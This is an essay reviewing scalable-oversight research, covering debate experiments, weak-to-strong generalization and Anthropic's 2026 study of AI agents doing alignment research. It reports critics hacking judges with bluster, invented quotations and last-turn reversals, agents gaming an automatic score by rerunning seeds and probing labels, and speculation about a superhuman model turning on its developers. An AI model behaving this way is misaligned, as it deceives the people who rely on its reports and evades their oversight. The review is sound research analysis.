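The proofs about debate describe ideal players, so researchers need experiments to find out whether real judges learn anything from real debates. They have changed what they measure in these experiments. In 2022 they asked whether reading arguments made a judge more accurate. From 2023 they mostly asked whether debate did better than consultancy. In 2026 several teams stopped treating the judge's accuracy as the main goal and measured the accuracy of the first debater's answer instead.

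### Arguments that did not help

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way of training a model, but in their experiment with handwritten digits they measured the judge's accuracy. Accuracy matters for training because a judge who picks the wrong side rewards the wrong answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from the same year, lists as an open question whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than humans at persuasion and deception.

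Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested the idea on people. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories. Fourteen writers read the passages and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with up to three quotations in support. Then 194 online workers, who could always look at the passage, had 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers. For some questions they also saw the quotations, and for others both the quotations and the arguments. They were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

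The team wrote that this was not strong evidence against debate in general, partly because the two arguments did not respond to each other. Within months, it tested that explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hiring professional writers to rebut the earlier arguments and giving judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant, and the team concluded that debate was not a helpful format for such questions.

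Both papers' titles state the failure, so this group did not hide it. Their comparison was also demanding, because it measured what arguments add when a judge already has the relevant evidence. Later experiments mostly left out this comparison.

### Consultancy as the baseline

Sam Bowman and Vishakh Padmakumar, who had worked on the two-round study, tried again with new colleagues and a different design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The team hid the story from the judge except for short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. They recruited 19 people, including 12 from New York University's debating team, and let judges question the debaters and decide when to stop. They also introduced the consultancy baseline, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training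 on human feedback, where a model may defend a false answer and nobody objects.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, there was no detectable difference between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

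The new baseline was harder to beat than an unaided judge, which would have been trivial. Judges couldn't see the story, and before 91% of the debates they gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. But the team did not repeat the comparison that debate had failed in 2022, between quotations alone and quotations with arguments, so the 84% can't be used to tell how much the arguments contributed.

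The team also developed consultancy in June 2023, four months after it started collecting data. It disclosed this and checked whether the uneven data collection could explain the result. One reader commented that the team would have presented any outcome as positive. Another replied that some of its members had already published two papers with null results in the titles.

Consultancy also becomes easier for debate to beat as consultants get better at lying. Judges did worse with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants, but better with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters. A growing lead for debate may therefore mean that debate improved, consultancy got worse, or both.

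### Whether better debaters help the judge

In its 2023 training run, Anthropic found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. According to the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan's team had set criteria for its preliminary experiments before training anything. Debaters had to argue sensibly for both answers, and the judge had to beat a "blind" judge who saw only the question and the two answers. The team did not expect the judge to match one who had read the passage.

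During training, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while the blind judge stayed at about 67%, so debate passed the test the team had set. Radhakrishnan suggested that current models were probably not capable enough to show the link with skill. This kind of explanation is easy to abuse, but other researchers soon tested it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) made debaters more persuasive without retraining them. One model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. On QuALITY questions, human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did.

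Arnesen and colleagues later pointed out two weaknesses in this result. The link between skill and accuracy was unclear among the strongest debaters, and the AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which made consultancy easy to beat.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on more than stories hidden from the judge. Their nine tasks, with 128 questions each, included mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the judge couldn't see the source text, but made little or no difference on most other tasks.

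The team wrote that consultancy was probably a weak baseline. It considered strong evidence for debate to be a judge clearly outscoring an unaided judge, and perhaps matching a judge who had the source text, but reported that "we see neither". This is how a team should report a result when a new baseline makes its method look better than the old one did. The team remained optimistic because it had not yet tested debate as a training method and because judges might improve if developers trained them to judge debates.

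Arnesen and colleagues did train the debaters in 2024, and the judge became four points more accurate. They also built harder versions of consultancy:

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

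Debate's nine-point lead over ordinary consultancy shrank to two points when the judge could read a case for each answer side by side. Judges were also as accurate after one-round debates, in which the debaters could not reply to each other, as after two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that refutation did not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions. This is a serious qualification, because the 2018 argument for debate was that an opponent can refute a lie, and the judge's accuracy probably improved for a different reason.

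### A critic instead of an opposing answer

Most of these experiments assigned each debater an answer to defend. In 2026 researchers turned to a format in which one model proposes its own solution and another criticises it. This let them ask whether debate improves the solutions themselves.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, still measured the judge's performance. They let the critic either agree or disagree with a solution, and compared this with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own answer. Debate helped the judge in three of five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges, on programming and logic problems. After adding mathematics problems, the team reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate helped in five of eight.

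The researchers measured success by macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. They had a good reason to use it instead of accuracy. In one consultancy run, the judge approved every solution and was 60.8% accurate because that share of the solutions was correct, but its macro-F1 was 0.378.

Julian Michael objected in a comment that the measure might favour debate, because a judge who guesses at random scores better on it by splitting verdicts evenly than by nearly always agreeing. Elasky and colleagues published the plain accuracies only after Michael asked for them. The conclusion held on this older measure, with debate's gains ranging from 0.6 to 10.9 percentage points and reaching statistical significance in five of the eight pairings.

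Michael's other objection is harder to answer. Because the critic is free to agree, the format looked to Michael more like an elaborate way of grading answers than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing, and that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In one of the pairings that gained most, the judge was right 87.5% of the time when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Because the judge followed the critic this closely, its improvement shows that it had a better adviser, but not that it can tell a good argument from a bad one.

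### Better answers from a fooled judge

In July 2026, Wells and colleagues published an experiment that separated the quality of the answers from the quality of the judging. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a much smaller model as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose during training with the critic, and ended up between that of a model trained on the judge's opinion alone and that of one trained on the correct answers.

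Meanwhile, the judge got worse. In the four-turn version, it increasingly rejected correct solutions after the first 50 or so training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it began by agreeing with the solver, then reversed itself in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

A model can still learn mathematics from such a judge if the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Suppose it accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones. It rejects 90% of correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns five times as much reward on average as an incorrect one, so training that compares several attempts at the same problem will favour the correct ones.

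The evidence is thin. Wells and colleagues reported runs from a single random seed and admitted that they had worked harder on the debate instructions than on the baseline instructions. When they used a judge as strong as the debaters, all the methods did about equally well. Kenton and colleagues add that the solver could already do most of the problems, and they think this is why the July team had limited the length of the solver's reasoning.

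Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a related result in 2026 without training any models. It had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. It then selected the solutions the judge liked best, as a rough substitute for training. On programming problems, selecting by the judge's opinion alone produced more convincing but less accurate solutions. Adding a critique prevented this, but choosing the most damaging critiques instead of random ones brought no measurable further benefit.

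The group says it ultimately cares about the solver's accuracy after training, not necessarily the judge's. Its main results rest on only 28 questions in three fields, and it concedes that it could have missed a small benefit from stronger critiques.

Google DeepMind's study followed in August. Kenton and colleagues gave the solver no reward for correct answers as such, but used the answer key afterwards to measure accuracy at its peak:

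| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The estimate that debate closed 45% of the gap is uncertain because the accuracy with correct answers comes from a single training run. If that accuracy were one point lower, the estimate would be 57%, and if it were one point higher, 37%. The team also pooled several debate runs with different word limits and instructions, and estimated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. They warn that this probability is overconfident because the calculation treats different attempts at the same problem as independent.

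Kenton and colleagues consider another finding more important than the two points. Accuracy fell after its peak when the judge worked alone but not with debate, and with debate the judge's verdicts kept tracking the answer key for much longer. On a task without an answer key, a developer can't see the peak and stop there, so a method whose accuracy doesn't decline afterwards is valuable.

However, the team got this result only with word limits on critiques. In their post on the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without the limits. Khan and colleagues had already capped debaters at 150 words per argument in 2024, for the similar reason that AI judges favour long arguments. The team therefore did not invent the limit to excuse a bad result, but debate training now seems to depend on it.

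The table follows the measure of success through all of these experiments.

| Year | Experiment | What counted as debate working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI's physics debates | Judges right more than 90% of the time | No figure published |
| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues, one round | Judge more accurate than with the story and quotations alone | No gain |
| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | The same | 72.2% against 74.8%, not significant |
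| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | Judge more accurate than with consultancy | 84% against 74% with people debating; 78% against 80% with GPT-4 |
| 2023 | *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Judge more accurate than a blind judge, and more so with better debaters | 77.7% against 67%; no strong link to skill |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | Judge more accurate than with consultancy, and more so with better debaters | 88% against 78% for human judges; accuracy rose with persuasiveness |
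| 2024 | Kenton and colleagues | Judge more accurate than with consultancy or alone | Better than consultancy; mixed against the judge alone |
| 2024 | Arnesen and colleagues | Judge more accurate as training improves the debaters | Four-point gain |
| 2026 | Elasky and colleagues | Judge's macro-F1 higher than with consultancy | Gains in five of eight pairings |
| 2026 | Wells and colleagues | First answer more accurate | Gain, while the judge rejected more correct answers |
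| 2026 | Arcadia Alignment | First answer more accurate | Critiques generally helped; selecting stronger ones did not |
| 2026 | Kenton and colleagues | First answer more accurate, with the judge still reliable | 74.7% against 72.6%; judge held up under word limits |

### Is the first answer the right thing to measure?

A defender of the change can start from the 2018 proposal, which was about training. Once training is over, Kenton and colleagues discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the merits of the case. Even if the critic lies, they count the protocol as working so long as the solver's first answers are correct and aligned. On this view, the experiments of 2022 to 2024 measured the judge mainly because most of them involved no training, and because a debater with an assigned answer has no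 first answer of its own to improve.

The timing is also evidence against the charge that researchers moved the goalposts. They changed the task so that the model chose its own answer, which is closer to how a developer would use debate. They did not go looking for a more lenient measure after an experiment in which the judge failed.

The kind of mistake a judge makes also matters. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer reinforces the model's flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. If a critic makes a judge too quick to reject answers, most of the judge's mistakes will therefore be the less harmful kind.

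But the case for debate always rested partly on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a debater who wants to win has a reason to be honest. When a critic wins by bluster against correct solutions, that claim is false in that setting, even if the solutions improve. The solver's rising accuracy shows only that a biased reward can still contain some useful information. In the August study, the solver's accuracy rose for a while even when the judge had no critic.

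The distinction matters in practice on fuzzy tasks, where nobody can check whether the first answers are getting better, so a developer has to rely on an argument for why training should improve them. An argument that the reward follows the truth fails when the judge is fooled. A developer could argue instead that a fooled judge usually does no harm, but the two training experiments had conflicting results on this. In July, accuracy kept rising while the critic hacked the judge, whereas in August accuracy collapsed until the team imposed limits.

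Other parts of the August study add to the doubt. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A rebuttal from the solver made the judge more reliable, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. In another test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic made slow progress, even though a separate run had shown that the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Knowing the truth gave little advantage in persuading the judge, at least in this setting.

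It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training an adversarial critic alongside the solver. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critique did as well as the most damaging ones. But in preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that critics not trained alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. If Arcadia's result holds up, developers may prefer a second opinion to a debate.

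Researchers can legitimately switch to measuring the first answer as long as they keep reporting how well the judge does. The July and August teams both did this. Wells and colleagues suggested that judge hacking might be their most important observation, and Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's performance, so readers can still see a failure by the older standard in their results. A team would be moving the goalpost if it reported only the solver's accuracy and called debate a success while the critic was fooling the judge.

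### Barnes's demand for very high reliability

An earlier and bigger change than the one from judges to answers attracted less attention. OpenAI's team had replaced baselines with a fixed target of 90%, but nearly everyone who followed went back to baselines. Barnes objected to this in 2025, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of prover-estimator debate. She wanted experiments with well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with the questions, and she wanted researchers to ask whether debate gave the correct answer "with very high reliability", not just whether it beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

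Her reason was partly practical. Detecting a small margin takes many debates, so each one has to be shallow and use few resources. Irving agreed and said he had recently made the same point to Pfau, because such a high standard had set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones.

The arithmetic supports her. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 74% to 84%, a team needs about 250 debates and 250 consultancies. Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. If researchers claimed that debate gives the right verdict 99% of the time, and that were true, three or more wrong verdicts in 30 debates would occur in only about one experiment in 300. Thirty long, careful debates could therefore be enough to refute the claim. Confirming it would take far more work, as it should in a safety test, because a team would need about 300 debates in a row without a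 mistake to be 95% confident of 99% reliability.

No later experiment with human judges reported an overall accuracy above 90%. Khan and colleagues came closest, with 88%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because some of the QuALITY questions were faulty and the judges had little time. But Michael and colleagues report that when judges were at least 95% confident in their verdict on a debate, they were right only 88% of the time. More hopefully, the two best judges in the same data made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them. Experiments with better-trained judges, which Barnes requested, may be the way to find out whether debate can be that reliable more generally.

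Proponents can reply, correctly, that training does not need a nearly perfect judge if the judge's mistakes are random. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of examples, so a two-point gain over a baseline is still a gain. But training reinforces whatever works, including exploiting the judge's systematic mistakes, as when the solver in the August study learned to impersonate the judge. An average measured before training does not show how well the judge will resist such exploitation.

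The August study comes closer to what Barnes asked for than the experiments without training do, because it followed the judge while a model was trying to exploit it. Its results are still far from very high reliability, since even at its best the solver trained with debate got about one problem in four wrong.

The return to baselines did not turn any particular negative result into a success, and the 2022 teams failed even against their own baseline. But it did change what the field could call progress. A protocol that raises accuracy from 74% to 84% counts as a success in this literature, though it would have failed the test OpenAI set in 2020. Researchers could restore the older standard and keep their baselines by also reporting how often judges are confidently wrong, as Michael and colleagues did.

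## Whether weak-to-strong generalization was offered as a solution

Debate researchers changed how they measured success, but a critic could accuse researchers working on weak-to-strong training of changing what the work was for. OpenAI presented it in December 2023 as a step towards aligning AI systems smarter than people. By 2026 researchers were also using it as a test problem for comparing methods and trying out AI agents. They would have moved the goalposts if they had given it that role only because the method disappointed them.

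The 2023 documents don't support the accusation that the goalposts moved, because OpenAI's researchers described both roles from the start. Anthropic's explanation of a failed trial in 2026 is harder to judge.

### What OpenAI tested

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task: 22 sets of language questions, each turned into a choice between two answers; chess puzzles with a best move to find; and OpenAI's own data on which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

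| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | About 0.5 when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | Nearly 0.8 with a "confidence loss" |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the gap was small | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels up in steps |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Higher by 0.1 to 0.2 after extra training in generating text |

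Plain training always pushes the student towards the supervisor's label. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used adds a second term, which strengthens the student's confidence in its own answer even when the label contradicts it. If the student leans towards "true" and the label is "false", the two terms push it in opposite directions, and the student can keep its answer.

The figures of 0.5 and 0.8 come from the paper's introduction and understate how much the loss helped when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made small students slightly worse.

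Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which could have inflated the results. As a safeguard, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

The trends are less encouraging than the best figures. As the student got larger, PGR rose on language questions, fell on chess puzzles, and stayed low on the preference data. For weak-to-strong generalization to keep working as AI systems move further ahead of their human supervisors, PGR would need to rise with student size generally, and it did so on only one of the three kinds of task.

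On the preference data, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse as they learned their supervisors' mistakes, even before they had seen every training example once. Stopping at the peak would have added about 0.05 to PGR, but finding the peak required the correct answers. Google DeepMind's debate experiment had the same problem in 2026.

### Why the results may be too optimistic

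Burns and colleagues named two "disanalogies" between their experiment and people supervising superhuman systems. Both could make the results look better than they should.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls the first difference between its experiments and the future problem imitation saliency. A future model that has read a lot of human writing will be very good at predicting what people think. If developers train it on human labels, the easiest thing for it to learn may be to answer as the human labeller would, mistakes included. The students in the experiments had no similar practice predicting small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did.

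The team tested an extreme version of this problem by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to every question, which made the supervisor trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

In another experiment, the team replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones. The student then did far better than its labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. Performance gap recovered (PGR) therefore depends on what kind of mistakes a supervisor makes as well as how many, so we may not learn much about human supervisors from a PGR measured with GPT-2's mistakes.

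The second disanalogy is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data probably included people's answers to similar questions, so the weak labels only had to bring out something the model had already been trained on. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly answered examples often worked about as well as further training. Superhuman knowledge won't appear in human writing, and knowledge that a model has developed on its own may be harder to elicit.

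Burns and colleagues had some evidence that leakage was not the whole explanation. They used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise two stronger vision models pretrained on unlabeled images. PGR was 0.58 for one and 0.42 for the other.

These disanalogies are reasons to doubt both that the method would work on superhuman systems and that the experiment is a good test of such methods. Weak-to-strong training is therefore still open to criticism when it is described as a test problem.

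### What OpenAI claimed at the launch

Burns and colleagues called their methods "proofs-of-concept" and said they were not recommending them for practical use. None of the methods worked in every setting. The team thought a solution would require substantial progress in making experiments more realistic, developing methods that keep working as models improve, and understanding why the methods work.

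The team also expressed much larger hopes in the same paper. They wrote that, with a lot more progress, weak supervisors might be able to draw reliable knowledge out of much stronger models. Developers might then build superhuman reward models and use them to align superhuman systems. In an appendix, the team described weak-to-strong techniques as a possible "key ingredient" of OpenAI's alignment plan and said the aim was to align the first model able to automate alignment research.

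Burns and colleagues also proposed using their setup as a test problem in the original paper. In their discussion of earlier research, they wrote that it "can be used to compare scalable oversight methods, generalization-based methods, and more", so this use was not invented later to rescue a failed method.

Jan Leike, a co-author, discussed the method's place in OpenAI's plans that same month in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He wrote that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly. In practice, he expected to combine them, for example by having people judge debates and then training a strong model to extend their verdicts to new ones.

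Leike also disliked relying on the method because, on a task that nobody can check, developers have to take what he called a "leap of faith" that the model has learned the right thing. He thought a superhuman model would probably know when they were taking that leap, which would make it a natural moment for the model to turn on them. If developers didn't want to take the leap, he thought they could still use the method to check a model they had trained in another way.

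In his rough arithmetic, the method accounts for a modest part of what alignment would require. He wanted to align models with up to 10,000 times the effective compute of a human-level system, or four factors of ten, though he called that figure a rough guess. Even if plain weak-to-strong training covered only one of those factors, he thought people's ability to judge work they couldn't produce should cover one or two more. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the rest.

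OpenAI's public messages mostly presented the work as a research direction. Its announcement used the phrase "simple analogy" and called the method a proof of concept. OpenAI also started a $10 million grant programme, and its *Superalignment Fast Grants* presents weak-to-strong generalization as the question of whether people can understand and control how strong models generalize from weak supervision.

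Some descriptions of the work were more ambitious. A few days before the release, Burns told an audience that the paper covered "a new research direction for solving alignment". The announcement said the work let researchers "directly tackle" a central challenge of aligning superhuman models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) went further, describing an "automated supervision method" that a weaker network could use to keep a stronger one from producing harmful output.

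OpenAI repeatedly claimed that the problem had become tractable and that researchers could now make rapid progress on it, and this is the fairest claim to compare with the later results. OpenAI had not claimed to have a working method, though a reader of that article could easily have thought it did. It had published the worst result on the same day as the best.

Burns and colleagues also wrote that if their findings were never useful with current models, it would be evidence that they were on the wrong track. As an example of a practical milestone, they suggested aligning GPT-4 to follow instructions using only GPT-3-level supervision. They set no deadline, so it is unclear when a lack of useful results would count as a negative result.

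### A phenomenon, a method and a test problem

Part of the confusion comes from the term "weak-to-strong generalization", which people use for something that happens in training, for techniques that try to make it happen, and for the experimental setup for studying both. People make a different claim with each use, and any of these claims could be wrong.

| Meaning | What would count as failure | Evidence so far |
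|---|---|---|
| A phenomenon: strong students do better than their weak supervisors | Students usually do no better | Burns and colleagues saw it in nearly every setting they tried |
| A method: developers align superhuman systems by training them on weak labels | The systems copy human mistakes, or go wrong where people can't check | Nobody can test it directly yet, but experiments with smaller models have produced both problems |
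| A test problem: methods that work on small models also work on large ones | Methods that do well on small models don't help large ones | One leading method gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 |

The uses were already mixed together in December 2023. Ansh's *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* treated scalable oversight and weak-to-strong techniques as two approaches to one problem and recommended comparing them in the same experiments. Ansh could not see how to become confident that the techniques would work on a model scheming against its developers, but he didn't consider this fatal.

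In early 2025, people in the field were still asking whether weak-to-strong generalization was an alignment technique at all. One answer was that it is a research area and a phenomenon, and becomes a technique only when someone specifies what the human supervisors do and how the student learns from them. This suggests that the original terms were unclear, not that anyone had changed them to hide a failure.

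Other researchers tested the method for safety problems that PGR can't reveal. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had weak models teach strong ones to prefer harmless answers, while also training the strong models on a conflicting goal. The strong models made more mistakes, as expected. In almost all of the experiments, some of the new mistakes were in cases that the strong model understood and its supervisor did not. This problem grew with the capability gap between the two models.

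Yang and colleagues call this deception, but their results could arise without any intention to deceive. A weak supervisor's labels are least certain in these cases, so the competing goal may have overridden them most easily there. The finding is still a problem for the method, because PGR measures only how many mistakes a student makes, and a developer also needs to know whether the supervisor could have noticed them.

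Anthropic's research programme addressed the leap of faith more directly. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied ways of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't supply reliable labels. Some use no labels, and others use labels only for easy questions. Such methods can look very good on ordinary benchmarks. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) lists several that have matched training on correct answers.

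Canavan and colleagues made the tests more realistic by using data with a prominent feature other than truth, training sets in which nearly all the examples were of one kind, and questions with no correct answer. No method did reliably well on all three. When they asked about the truth of political statements, for example, most methods picked up the statements' political leaning instead. One method marked all liberal answers as correct.

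Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods, but they note that these methods rely on similar confidence losses. Their results bear on an assumption that Burns and colleagues listed in 2023, that the concept developers want will be natural enough to the model to draw out. In these experiments, another concept was often more natural to the model. Canavan and colleagues warn that on a real task, with no correct answers to check against, people might not notice this until the method failed catastrophically.

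Research has also made progress on reward modelling, the task with the worst results in 2023. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) presents a method called ANCHOR. When the test data resembled the training data, reward models trained with ANCHOR on weak labels did about as well as ones trained on correct labels. On unfamiliar data, they fell 5.45 points short of models trained on correct labels for that data. But models trained on correct labels for the original data also fell 5.22 points short, so the weak labels account for only about 0.2 points of the gap.

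Weak-to-strong training has also been used to make models more capable. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training with a small model that specialises in mathematics raised a stronger model's score on hard science questions from 38.9 to 56.5. A simpler way of learning from the same small model raised it to 54.4. This has some practical use, but it doesn't show that people can supervise models on work they can't check.

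### The April 2026 study

By the time Anthropic set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong training, it had become mainly a test problem. Wen and colleagues chose it because performance gap recovered (PGR) can be scored automatically, which lets agents try ideas without a person judging each one. They allowed any method of drawing out the strong model's abilities, whether or not it involved generalization, and used the 2023 method as one of the baselines.

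Anthropic still presented weak-to-strong generalization as a possible part of the solution, however. It wrote that if the agents found much better methods that worked across many fields, the company could use those methods to train AI systems to judge fuzzy tasks, such as planning a research project. This repeats the original hope, which suggests that the researchers had not retreated to calling weak-to-strong generalization a test problem.

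The human researchers' PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences is about what Burns and colleagues got on similar data in 2023 with extra training in generating text. The comparison is rough because the models and datasets differ, but it doesn't suggest that people had made the rapid progress OpenAI expected. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some abused this. They reran training with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result. They also changed one answer at a time to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues had tested the agents' ideas on entirely separate data, and they concluded that others should do the same.

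On those separate datasets, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code. A second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in code. The second method depended heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, and these were much less accurate for code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems and data on which chat answers were more helpful. This method had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. It works roughly as follows:

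1. Ask the strong model, before training, which of two answers is better. Repeat the question with different wording and with the answers in a different order.
2. Estimate how likely the weak supervisor is to be wrong about each example.
3. Combine the strong model's preference with the supervisor's label to get a corrected label.
4. Train the strong model on the corrected labels, and use its new predictions to correct them again.

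Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and labels answer B as better. If the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, the combined estimate for A is about 63%, and the method changes the label to A. If the strong model gives A only 55%, the combined estimate is about 34%, and the label stays B. The method can correct a mistake only when the strong model gives the other answer a high enough probability.

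On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and Wen and colleagues say this is why the gain was only half a point.

The two accounts of this trial differ on which method it used. Anthropic's public summary says it used the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated this while stressing that the gains had disappeared in production. Wen and colleagues describe the method as one of the top-performing ones and list it at 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The summary therefore made the failure look worse for Anthropic than it was. Wen and colleagues did not try the method behind the headline figure on a production model.

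### Whether poor elicitation is a fair explanation

Wen and colleagues suspected poor elicitation rather than a fundamental flaw in the method. They had asked Sonnet 4 to choose between A and B with a single token, without letting it reason first or measuring the probability it assigned to each full answer. The five tests can show whether this explanation was fair.

Both the technical report and Anthropic's public summary openly state that the trial produced no significant gain. However, the short overview at the top of the technical report omits the trial and says that the agents' success suggests automating this kind of research is already practical.

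Researchers only partly kept the old standard. Nobody replaced accuracy with an easier measure, but Wen and colleagues report performance gap recovered (PGR) only for the small models. For Sonnet 4, they report a gain in points without saying how large the gap was. A half-point gain would be a PGR of 0.25 if the gap was two points, but only 0.05 if it was ten.

The explanation does imply a new prediction. If the scoring was at fault, a better way of asking should give Sonnet 4 clearer preferences, and the same method should then improve its training. This prediction could turn out to be false, and it would be fairly easy to test. However, Wen and colleagues didn't quantify the improvement they expected, and they called the better scoring methods unexplored without committing to try them.

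There is no sign that Wen and colleagues had warned about single-token scoring before the trial. Their own earlier results give their explanation some support, because another method had failed on code when the strong model's initial answers were poor. Weak preferences had therefore caused trouble in two different places, which makes the explanation more believable and the problem look less like bad luck. They concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets on which the agents found them.

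There is little evidence of changed confidence, as with most of these revisions. Wen and colleagues gave no probabilities. In the August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose problems that public benchmarks can measure, "as opposed to hard-to-supervise alignment tasks like scalable oversight". They said they chose these problems because success on them is measurable and automating them is comparatively safe. They did not cite the Sonnet 4 result as a reason.

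That follow-up did succeed on a large model. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap between an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and a perfect safety score, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 designed training methods, which were tested on benchmarks, rather than supplying weak labels for Opus to learn from. Citing this result as proof that the April method works at scale would be moving the goalpost, and Anthropic has not cited it that way.

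By these tests, the explanation is a legitimate revision, but it still needs an experiment to check it. Wen and colleagues admitted the failure and named a cause that others can check. If better scoring gives Sonnet 4 clear preferences and the method still doesn't help, they will have to drop the explanation. If they respond to each failure by naming another untried way of asking, the explanation will become the kind of excuse Mayo forbids.

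Even if they are right, weak-to-strong training still failed at its main purpose, which is to elicit what the strong model already knows. Wen and colleagues noticed the failure because they could score Sonnet 4 on held-out data. On a task that people cannot check, developers would not have that score and might go ahead with a model that had learned little beyond its supervisor's mistakes.

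## Whether aiming at an automated alignment researcher is a retreat

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reported that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels don't benefit from reasoning. Methods like debate help a judge by giving it more to reason about. But if a label records a quick impression, such as which of two poems a reader preferred, a long argument about the poems may not help the judge predict it. If Leike is right, the methods could still work on fuzzy tasks that benefit from careful thought. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how badly the methods did.

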